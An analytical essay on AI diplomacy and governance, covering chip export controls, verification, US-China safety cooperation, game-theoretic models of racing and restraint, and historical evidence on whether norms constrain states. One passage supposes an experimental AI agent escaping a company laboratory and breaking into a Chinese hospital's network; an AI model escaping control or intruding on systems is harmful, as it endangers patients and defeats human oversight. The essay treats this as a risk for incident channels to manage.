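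They also have a political objection. Because officials never defined what it means to turn AI into a weapon, they have no fixed standard for deciding which chips to restrict, and commercial interests can change the limits. Four months into the 2025 framework, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it as a burden on industry and diplomacy. That December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for what Pillsbury reports was 25% of the revenue. Reactions to the November rule fit this criticism. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, said it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and also "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)), a lead that even a well-intentioned Chinese company could threaten.

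Defenders can reply that the controls were never meant to stop small drones. The bureau's stated aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models, which pose other dangers, such as large-scale cyberattacks. Computing power also limits how many copies of a model a state can run at once, and ten thousand copies searching for flaws in a power grid's software are more dangerous than ten. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, at the center of the American debate over these controls. If AI research comes to depend mostly on AI, the country with more chips could pull ahead quickly.

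The DeepSeek example is also weaker than it looks. Training a large model on slower chips still takes a great many of them, so the company's success may mean that the limit was too generous, not that computing power doesn't matter. China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed models, which suggests that four years of controls haven't given the United States a long lead. But Chinese companies could rent restricted chips throughout those years, so nobody yet knows what the controls would achieve if they also covered rentals.

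The two sides are mostly right about different weapons. Chip controls can slow the development of frontier models, but they do almost nothing to limit the software in a drone. Gupta and Reddie say that computing power still has some relevance. They propose that independent evaluators test what AI systems can do, such as whether a model can write working attacks on software, and that export limits then be adjusted to the results. This would give the limits a clearer purpose. But if the tests showed that cheap, widely sold hardware was enough to guide a weapon, the government could hardly ban its sale to everyone. Their definition of weaponization is also very broad, since it can cover AI that improves an army's logistics. Testing what a system can do also wouldn't show how a foreign army is using it.

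### Would better verification help?

Better monitoring wouldn't strictly change a technology's place in the table, because Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability as a property of the technology and of how states deploy it. It could still make an agreement possible. Some scholars think better spy satellites made the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement to differences between the Soviet rockets themselves. Both the satellites and the rocket differences probably mattered, because a silo helps identify a missile only if observers can see the silo.

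AI inspections would benefit most from a technology that reveals less to inspectors. Suppose every advanced chip kept a tamper-proof record of how much computing it had done and which other chips it had worked with, but not of the data or the model. Inspectors could then confirm that nobody had trained a model above an agreed size, without learning anything about the owner's customers. This would make a limit on large training runs much easier to check, which matters for agreements between rivals. The records wouldn't show whether the finished model was used to plan deliveries or air strikes, and they wouldn't help inspectors detect a small targeting model.

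Governments could also change AI's place in the table by using it differently, as the Soviet Union did with its missiles when it moved them into silos. If armed forces ran their AI only in their own data centres, inspectors could visit commercial ones with less risk of exposing military secrets. But the main worry might then be hidden military sites, and armies would lose some of the convenience of commercial services. The Pentagon is instead bringing commercial models onto its own platform and asking their developers to permit any lawful use. As armies rely more on the same models as civilians, it becomes harder to inspect civilian uses without exposing military ones.

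## Can rival states cooperate on AI safety while they compete?

Rival states can cooperate on AI safety when what they share prevents accidents without helping either side win. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though neither agreed to slow down or to let inspectors into its laboratories. Such a channel needs very little monitoring, so it avoids most of the monitoring problems that prevented limits on anti-satellite weapons. It is much less clear that rivals could agree on something that would require one of them to give up a lead.

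### Locks for an enemy's bombs

The best precedent for giving safety knowledge to an enemy is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible: both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

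Locks that stopped a rogue officer from firing a Soviet bomb made Americans safer without making Soviet missiles more accurate or more numerous. A government that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire, but that risk was speculative, unlike the danger of an unauthorised launch.

The Americans shared the principle of a simple lock with the Soviet Union, their most dangerous enemy, but not their own codes or warhead designs. Sharing became harder as engineers built later locks deeper into the weapon, because explaining the lock then meant explaining part of the bomb. When China, a much weaker rival, asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because helping would have revealed too much about American weapons.

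Some AI safety methods might be as easy to share as the early locks on nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that techniques for reliably stopping an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval could be among them, provided that sharing them reveals nothing sensitive. Other methods also make AI systems more useful. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models behave better, but a country that taught this method to a rival would also help the rival improve its products.

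### What could rivals work on together?

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks of working with a rival on technical AI safety:

- The work might advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It might expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who study how AI could attack a power grid, for instance, need to know the grid's weak points.
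- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The second risk is relative gains. The researchers then compare four areas of work and judge the first two below easier for rivals to cooperate on than the other two.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Revealing secret hardware; backdoors that let a rival fake compliance | Better |
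| **Protocols** | A common definition of an "AI incident" | States may push standards that favour their own companies | Better |
| **Infrastructure** | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may misuse it or tamper with it | Worse |
| **Evaluations** | Joint tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Revealing what a country knows about cyberattacks, or how to get more out of a model | Worse |

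Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. Verification is riskier, but rival states can develop a method together before either lets inspectors in. A government is also more likely to trust a checking device that its own engineers helped to build. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when each measured the force of an underground nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing the danger of backdoors by developing the technology in the open and paying people who find flaws.

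Testers try to find the best a model can do, and their methods can improve its performance even though testing doesn't change the model itself. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later put the instruction into products. The risk of testing models jointly with a rival depends heavily on what is tested. Two rivals could safely compare how often their models invent facts, but a joint test of hacking ability would reveal much more.

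This ranking is the researchers' own judgement, and they deliberately left out how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Some of the easiest work may be easy because it changes so little. For example, agreeing on a shared definition of an incident doesn't require either side to give anything up. Verification is more valuable, because any future limit on training would depend on it.

American and Chinese researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers, although Americans still do most of their AI safety research without foreign co-authors. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University that began in October 2019 and has had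 twelve rounds. It contrasts this with official cooperation on climate change, which shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term. An unofficial dialogue is harder for a president to end, but its participants can't commit their governments to anything.

### Is restraint rational for both sides?

Joint research doesn't change the race between states, but two law professors argue for restraining it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* adds that states can constrain development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Their case needs both claims, because a government that wants a deal may still refuse one it can't check.

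Whether restraint is rational depends on the payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs 1 and a country that builds them first can take 2 from its rival. Each country does better by building, no matter what the other does, so both build and end up 1 worse off than if neither had. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, neither country can safely choose the restraint that would benefit both.

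AI may differ because racing to develop it could destroy what the countries are competing for. As a made-up example, suppose two countries each get a payoff of 3 if both restrain themselves. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1. But racing by either country might cause a disaster, in which case both get −10 instead. A country's expected payoffs then depend on how likely a disaster is.

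| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **5% chance of disaster: restrain** | 3 | −0.5 |
| **5% chance of disaster: race** | 4.25 | 0.45 |
| **20% chance of disaster: restrain** | 3 | −2 |
| **20% chance of disaster: race** | 2 | −1.2 |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the countries again face the prisoner's dilemma. If it is 20%, each country prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that global AI competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a race, and that part of the "stag" is preventing mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other.

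The argument for restraint therefore depends mostly on both governments considering racing dangerous enough. In this example, the chance of disaster has to exceed about 13% before a government does best by holding back when its rival does. If racing while the other holds back were worth 9 instead of 5, that threshold would rise to about 32%. Governments act on their own beliefs about the risk and the payoffs, and experts disagree widely about both. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that he considers the prize very large.

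Root (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. He models a single round of the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the real-world payoffs, which can't be determined by mathematics alone.

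Even in a stag hunt, a country needs some confidence that its rival will show restraint. In this example, if the chance of disaster is 20%, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to restrain itself. If the chance of disaster is 15%, that threshold rises to 77%. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same point without numbers, but thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

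Audits could assure each government that its rival is holding back, if they could be done without exposing secrets. But they aren't enough when the chance of disaster seems low, because a government that is sure of its rival's restraint then gains most by racing. An agreement would also need a penalty for cheating. The simplest is that each side starts racing again as soon as it catches the other cheating, which works only if it finds out before the other has gained a decisive lead.

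### Who would a truce favour?

A pause can also put one side at a disadvantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get it to agree. By contrast, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, and gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

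Salib objects that a pause would preserve the American lead even if both countries obeyed it, while the institute objects that a country could cheat. To satisfy both, an agreement would have to be hard to cheat on and leave China a way to catch up with the United States.

Rival states can cooperate more easily when the leader is only slightly ahead. A Lawfare essay argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest for a powerful military technology is. China would have less reason to resent a freeze if it were about three months behind than if it were three years behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors also take the fewest precautions when the contest is close, so both sides would gain more from a truce. The leader may still refuse if it expects its lead to grow.

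### From Bletchley to Paris

Diplomacy on AI safety began well in November 2023, when the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration called many risks from AI "inherently international in nature" and recommended that states cooperate to address them, but it did not require joint work or set any limits.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states acknowledge common views or pursue the same goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The Bletchley summit was mostly coordination. The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI is a better example of collaboration. Its interim version appeared in May 2024 with contributions from 30 countries, including the United States and China. Rivals could work on it together because it reviewed published research.

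In the same month, American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated talks on AI, in Geneva. Six months later Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bucknall and colleagues describe this as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, but the statement covers only that decision. It leaves both countries free to use AI in early-warning systems or to advise a president before he decides.

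Neither side conceded much in the statement, since few leaders want to give away their authority over nuclear weapons. It may still be useful if it makes each government less afraid that the other has automated its response. But neither can check whether the other is complying, and a false warning from an AI system could mislead a human who is formally in control.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a declaration that China signed but the United States and Britain did not. The American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned there that too much regulation could stifle innovation. USIP, an American institute for peace research, attributes both refusals to a shared hands-off approach. That explanation fits the American position better than the British one. A British government spokesperson said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently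 address harder questions about national security.

By July 2025 the United States and China seemed further apart. *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, compares the action plans that the two countries published within days of each other. The American plan was titled "Winning the Race", while the Chinese one called for global governance through the UN. The article expresses doubt that the Trump administration would agree to substantive global talks on AI governance. It also notes how much the rivals depended on each other, since China processed 90% of rare earth minerals and the American company Nvidia had 92% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models.

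### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China revived direct talks in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May, and in September their officials met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to the White House. There, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

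After the leaders met, each government published its own account, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts are almost identical, except that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", where China wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence". The difference is probably harmless, but negotiators will have to settle whether the channel covers incidents with ordinary models.

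According to Lonergan, the Chinese account also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This extends the idea of the 2024 statement far beyond nuclear weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

Suppose an experimental AI agent escapes from an American company's laboratory and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Chinese officials might mistake this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation and might help the hospital stop the intrusion. The warning would give neither country an advantage over the other, although the American company would have to admit an embarrassing failure.

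*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent on 11 November as saying that the dialogue had begun. Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. At that point, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The common definition of an incident that Bucknall and colleagues recommended would be an obvious first step.

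The United States and China both have selfish reasons to talk. Former American officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States. These motives might help the talks last, as long as neither side concludes that it is giving away more than it learns.

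The choice of subjects also reflects national security. The American AI institute had already dropped bias and fairness, and Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* observes that a catastrophe in either of the remaining topics, cybersecurity and alignment, could undermine national security. The Trump administration was more willing to discuss a danger to the state than fairness in hiring, even though rivals might be expected to cooperate more easily on issues less tied to security. The two governments have separated a shared danger from their rivalry, but they have not separated ethics from security.

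### The United Nations and the Manchester Compact

Agreements between two powers leave out everyone else an accident might harm. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was planned to meet first in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is meant to assess evidence and the dialogue lets all member states discuss policy, but neither can impose rules. The United States nevertheless told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. It later agreed to talk directly to China, so it seems to object more to international bodies than to discussing AI risks with a rival.

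Britain wants to seek agreement through a smaller group, the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027 that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

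The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so a compact there would reach most of the important governments. But the G20 works by consensus, so each of them could weaken the text. The principle of human control should be the easiest part to agree on, since China already supports similar wording. Independent checks will be much harder, because governments would have to agree on who may inspect another country's laboratories.

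### Do talks survive only while they bind no one?

Sceptics can explain the whole record by saying that rivals discuss AI safety only as long as they don't have to give anything up. The dialogue and the incident channel fit that explanation. As Lonergan points out, they don't restrain innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they have no enforcement or verification. She therefore classes them not as arms control but as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

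The National Institute for Public Policy expects anything stricter to fail because the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed the rules. It compares this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that China's record of espionage and of planting cyberweapons in advance makes trust hard to establish, and that the United States shouldn't cooperate too early. It also advises against rushing to exploit a lead that is probably temporary.

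The sceptics' rule fits AI diplomacy to date better than it fits rivalries in general. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted binding limits on missiles, although missiles were easier to count than AI models are to inspect. The rule also fails to explain why two governments refused to sign the Paris declaration, which was not binding. The United States and China have not publicly tried to negotiate a binding limit on frontier AI, so the absence of one doesn't show whether they could agree on it.

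Nonbinding agreements can also be useful. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which obliged neither side to believe a message or act on it. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, American leaders used it to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, so that Soviet leaders wouldn't mistake them for an attack.

Messages sent over an AI channel would be harder to verify than those sent over the hotline. Soviet forces could compare the message about the fleet with what they saw, but China can't easily tell whether an American AI agent really escaped or whether an intelligence service sent it. The sender also has reasons to keep quiet, since a report reveals what its models can do and where its security failed. The agreement is easy to sign, but honest reports could harm the government that sends them, and neither government can be sure that the other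 would send them.

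## What evidence would show that AI norms change what states do?

A government that signs up to an AI norm and obeys it may only be doing what suits it. A country that promises not to build a weapon it can't afford will keep its promise whether or not the norm matters. Better evidence would be a government continuing to obey a norm that had begun to harm its interests, without a stronger state forcing it to.

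Researchers have collected little evidence on whether AI norms change what states do. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues found that scholarship on global AI rules mostly described them or gave policy advice. The most useful studies concern older norms on currencies, warships, landmines and nuclear weapons.

### Four explanations for good behaviour

Suppose a state pledges never to use AI to attack the computer networks of foreign hospitals, and for five years nobody sees it attack one. The norm may have prevented attacks that the state would otherwise have made. The state may have had little interest in such attacks anyway, because hospitals are usually poor military targets. A stronger state may have threatened to retaliate. Or the pledge may have been for show, worded to permit everything the state wants to do.

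The five quiet years fit all four explanations, which differ mainly in what they predict when circumstances change.

| Explanation | If obeying becomes costly | If outside pressure ends | What officials discuss in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The norm constrains** | The state often still obeys | It still obeys | Whether the act would be wrong, or would disgrace the country |
| **Interests coincide** | It stops obeying | Nothing changes | Whether the act would be useful |
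| **A stronger state coerces** | It obeys if punishment would cost more | It stops obeying when it sees an advantage | What the stronger state would do |
| **The signature is for show** | It breaks the pledge quietly or uses a loophole | It loses interest in the pledge | How the pledge looks and what its wording allows |

Norms and coercion can both explain the same event. If a powerful state retaliates for an attack on a hospital in a country it has no ties to, the target of the retaliation faces coercion, but the powerful state may be acting on a norm against attacking hospitals.

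### Easy promises

In the 1990s a group of scholars found that states mostly obey their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that violations usually come from unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or unexpected social change, and that punishment is rarely the right response. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that this evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

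They imagine a school board member comparing orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Because of this selection effect, observers may credit a norm with conduct that its supporters would have chosen anyway.

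Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The superpowers' missile limits of the 1970s look less impressive by this measure. The 1972 agreement froze launchers for long-range land-based missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The 1979 agreement left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Nobody knows how many weapons the two countries would have built without the agreements, so depth is always an estimate.

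Deep treaties are also harder to sustain, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. In a model of two countries that start with 100% tariffs, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even the threat of a permanent one can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. If AI follows the same pattern, states will probably keep unenforced pledges that require little of them and break those that require a lot.

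### Did the treaty change anything?

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure the selection effect for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as an importer's purchase of dollars to pay a foreign supplier. In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, and the others did so in 76%.

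Much of the change behind this seemingly large effect came before the promise. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, researchers can learn little about the drug by comparing the two groups.

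The political scientist Beth Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein's statistical model accounted for causes that can't be measured directly, such as a government's belief in liberal economics, which might lead it both to sign and to comply. She concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that von Stein's model still implied an effect of about 13 points, and that most of the difference from 27 points came from other modeling choices, such as how to handle time. When they held those choices fixed and added only the allowance for selection, the estimate fell from 14 points to 10 for countries with very recent restrictions. They also argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government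 that expects others to hold it to a promise has good reason to bring its policies into line before making it, so some of the early compliance may be an effect of the treaty.

Timing alone can't settle this, because both accounts predict that governments will change their conduct before signing. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) made a better comparison by looking at countries where power later moved from the right to the left. The new leaders had inherited the Article VIII commitment but had different preferences. It constrained them less than their predecessors but still had a significant effect.

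Together, these studies suggest that the treaty changed conduct, though by much less than the gap between 26% and 76%. A typical AI pledge might have less effect, because outsiders may never learn how an intelligence service uses a model, whereas businesses soon notice when they can't buy dollars.

### How a norm spreads

Norms can influence states without a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, the norm "cascades" as other governments adopt it to seem legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. Finally, people take it so much for granted that they stop debating it.

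Votes for women followed this pattern. After the first American women's rights convention, in 1848, it took about eighty years for twenty countries to give women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years, many without pressure from campaigners at home. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before a third of all states have adopted a norm, and that which states adopt it also matters. By May 1997, about 60 countries supported a ban on landmines. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of that year, and by December more than 120 countries had signed the treaty.

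Roughly 100 countries, well over a third of the total, want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they don't include several of the main producers. Even if many more countries quickly joined them, that would be weak evidence of changed conduct, because governments that join late to fit in may have nothing to give up. Most of the governments that banned landmines, for example, had no plans to lay any.

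Finnemore and Sikkink treat the existence of a norm and its effect on behaviour as separate questions. To show that a norm exists, they look for justifications. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty but felt obliged to explain why it still needed mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody had thought mines were wrong.

### Restraint in war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but not all. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that a norm against using the weapons also restrained the United States. Her later book of the same title points out that the Soviet Union didn't resort to nuclear weapons to avoid defeat in Afghanistan, even though the fighters there had none to retaliate with. Argentina attacked British territory in 1982 even though Britain had nuclear weapons, which suggests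 Argentina didn't expect Britain to use them.

The Korean War shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of the norm against using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box*, a review of Tannenwald's book, American planners had found suitable targets, but President Truman had ethical doubts and State Department advisers feared the political cost of using the bomb against Asian people a second time. The government also wanted to avoid a wider war with China and the Soviet Union. Tannenwald thinks the moral and political objections reinforced the policy of avoiding a wider war, so we can't tell whether those objections would have prevented nuclear use on their own.

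Some of the best evidence comes from officials who wanted to weaken a norm. In minutes later published by the U.S. State Department, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council how Britain and France had reacted to American suggestions about "normalizing the use of atomic weapons". Dulles was speaking in private and had no reason to flatter campaigners. His government would have had little reason to try to normalize the weapons if everyone had already considered them normal.

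Other limits have failed under pressure. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares three from the Second World War, on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and poison gas. Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the submarine rule, although a 1936 agreement clearly required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it. Germany and Britain never used gas against each other on the battlefield. This is evidence against the idea that the clearest rules hold best.

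Legro attributes the difference mainly to the culture of each armed service. Britain's air force had built itself around long-range bombing and Germany's submariners around sinking merchant ships, so both resisted limits on what they did best. Most armies disliked gas and had made few plans for it. Fear of retaliation probably also helped prevent its use, although the same fear didn't stop the two countries from bombing each other's cities.

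Restraint with military AI is harder to interpret when the military may not have wanted the technology anyway. An air force run by pilots, for example, may obey a limit on pilotless aircraft because it prefers piloted ones. Its compliance would be stronger evidence that the norm mattered if its commanders had asked for pilotless aircraft and the government had refused.

### Joining to deflect pressure

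A government may also help write a norm because staying out would be embarrassing. The political scientist Giovanni Mantilla studied the archives of the talks that produced the 1949 Geneva Conventions. Britain and France, which had colonies to control, did not want rules for conflicts inside a state's own territory. As support for such rules grew, both governments feared being isolated, so they stopped opposing the rules openly and worked for wording that would leave them flexibility. The resulting article requires humane treatment in armed conflicts "not of an international character" but does not define such conflicts.

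Some reluctant governments won't sign. *No False Promises*, by Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, contrasts the idea that leaders benefit from making promises they can't keep with the idea that leaders avoid making promises they might break. If the wording is vague enough, a leader can sign without expecting to break a promise.

Attendance at AI talks is poor evidence that a government accepts limits. The amendments it proposes may be better evidence. A state that asks for clear definitions and inspections probably expects the rule to matter, while one that asks for a broad national security exemption may only want to be seen taking part. But even an insincere promise can have effects later. International courts have convicted people of violating the 1949 Geneva Conventions' article on internal conflicts, an outcome its reluctant drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

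### Five tests for AI

The most important test is whether a state follows a norm when breaking it would give the state an advantage. Suppose a state has promised not to attack hospital networks, then learns during a war that its enemy's supply system depends on one. The state has an AI agent that could shut the network down, its generals want to use the agent, and no other country is likely to retaliate. If the state refrains, the norm has probably made a difference. The EU's rules for high-risk AI have not faced a full test of this kind because the EU postponed them.

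Private records are also evidence, because officials have less reason to pretend when they expect no audience. If the minutes show that a minister rejected the hospital attack because it was forbidden, the norm mattered more than if she rejected it because it was useless. Historians usually wait decades for such papers, but lawsuits can make them public sooner. An internal memorandum and emails became public within months in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. But officials who expect a lawsuit may write with a judge in mind.

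If a norm changes what a state does, it should also survive a change of government, and the test is stronger if the new government dislikes the norm. The American AI institute's tests for dangerous capabilities survived the change from Biden to Trump, but that is weak evidence, since the new administration wanted those tests for its own reasons. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, observes that American presidents increasingly make executive agreements or non-binding commitments instead of treaties that need the Senate's support. If a president keeps an AI commitment that he could cancel on his own, that is better evidence of the norm's effect than if he keeps one protected by law.

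Violators can also provide evidence if they hide what they did or make excuses for it. Between the world wars, naval treaties limited the size of warships, and Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20% larger than it had announced. Such secrecy is ambiguous evidence, because Japan also had a military reason to mislead its rivals. A public excuse is stronger evidence. If a state admits that its AI agent shut down a hospital but says the agent malfunctioned, it concedes that doing so on purpose would have been wrong. That helps show that the norm exists, but not that the state obeyed it.

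The final test is whether other states punish violators even when doing so harms their own interests. They mostly didn't under the naval treaties. Downs and colleagues cite a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about. Sanctions against an enemy are weak evidence, because a government may have wanted to impose them anyway. It would be stronger evidence if a country stopped sharing intelligence with a close ally that had used AI to attack a hospital.

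### How much should the evidence change our minds?

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% probability that a norm constrains a state, then sees the state comply when complying requires little sacrifice. The observer thinks the state had a 60% chance of complying if the norm constrains it and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The probability that the state is constrained and complies is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the probability that it is unconstrained and complies anyway is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. After seeing the state comply, the observer should raise the probability that the norm constrains it to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.21), or about 46%.

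| Evidence | Probability if the norm constrains | Probability if it doesn't | New probability that it constrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap compliance | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| Costly compliance | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% |
| Violation when compliance is costly | 0.6 | 0.95 | 21% |

All the starting numbers are illustrative. States are less likely to comply with a norm when they are strongly tempted to break it, even if the norm matters. Compliance under strong temptation is still better evidence that the norm matters, because it would be so surprising without the norm. A sceptic who started with a 10% probability that the norm matters would reach only 47% after seeing such compliance, so reasonable people could still disagree.

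The selection effect matters here too. If five states signed and complied because the norm required them to give up nothing, their behaviour has a common cause, and the five cases provide little more evidence than one. An observer who treated each as separate evidence would raise the probability from 30% to 93%.

### What secrecy hides

Secrecy weakens the evidence even when compliance would require a real sacrifice, because a state that seems to comply may be cheating. Suppose a state that breaks the norm has a 20% chance of keeping the violation secret. The probability that it appears to comply is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 if the norm constrains it, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 if the norm doesn't. After seeing apparent compliance, an observer would put the probability that the norm constrains the state at 48%, down from 77% without secrecy. That is barely higher than when compliance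 requires little sacrifice. With AI, the chance of concealment could easily exceed 20%, since a forbidden use may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph.

Secrecy also hides a norm's successes. If a general proposes attacking a hospital network and a lawyer talks him out of it in a classified meeting, outsiders see only that no attack took place. The lack of public evidence that AI norms work is therefore a reason for uncertainty, not by itself a reason to think they don't.

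### If norms change what states want

*Constructivism and Peaceful Change* recounts how scholars long treated norms as by-products of material conditions, until constructivists argued that norms can shape behaviour in their own right. Constructivists object to weighing norms against interests as rival causes, because if a norm changes what a government wants, obeying it no longer feels like a sacrifice. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the Red Cross, which had to persuade commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims. An observer who met those commanders later might have concluded that they followed the norm only because it suited them.

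The objection also affects how to read von Stein's results. One of her examples of a hidden cause is a government whose leaders "convert" to the IMF's economic ideas and sign Article VIII about four years later. Her method rightly excludes the effects of that conversion from the estimated effect of the legal promise. But a constructivist would say that the conversion was itself an effect of the norm, and that signing was only the last step in that process.

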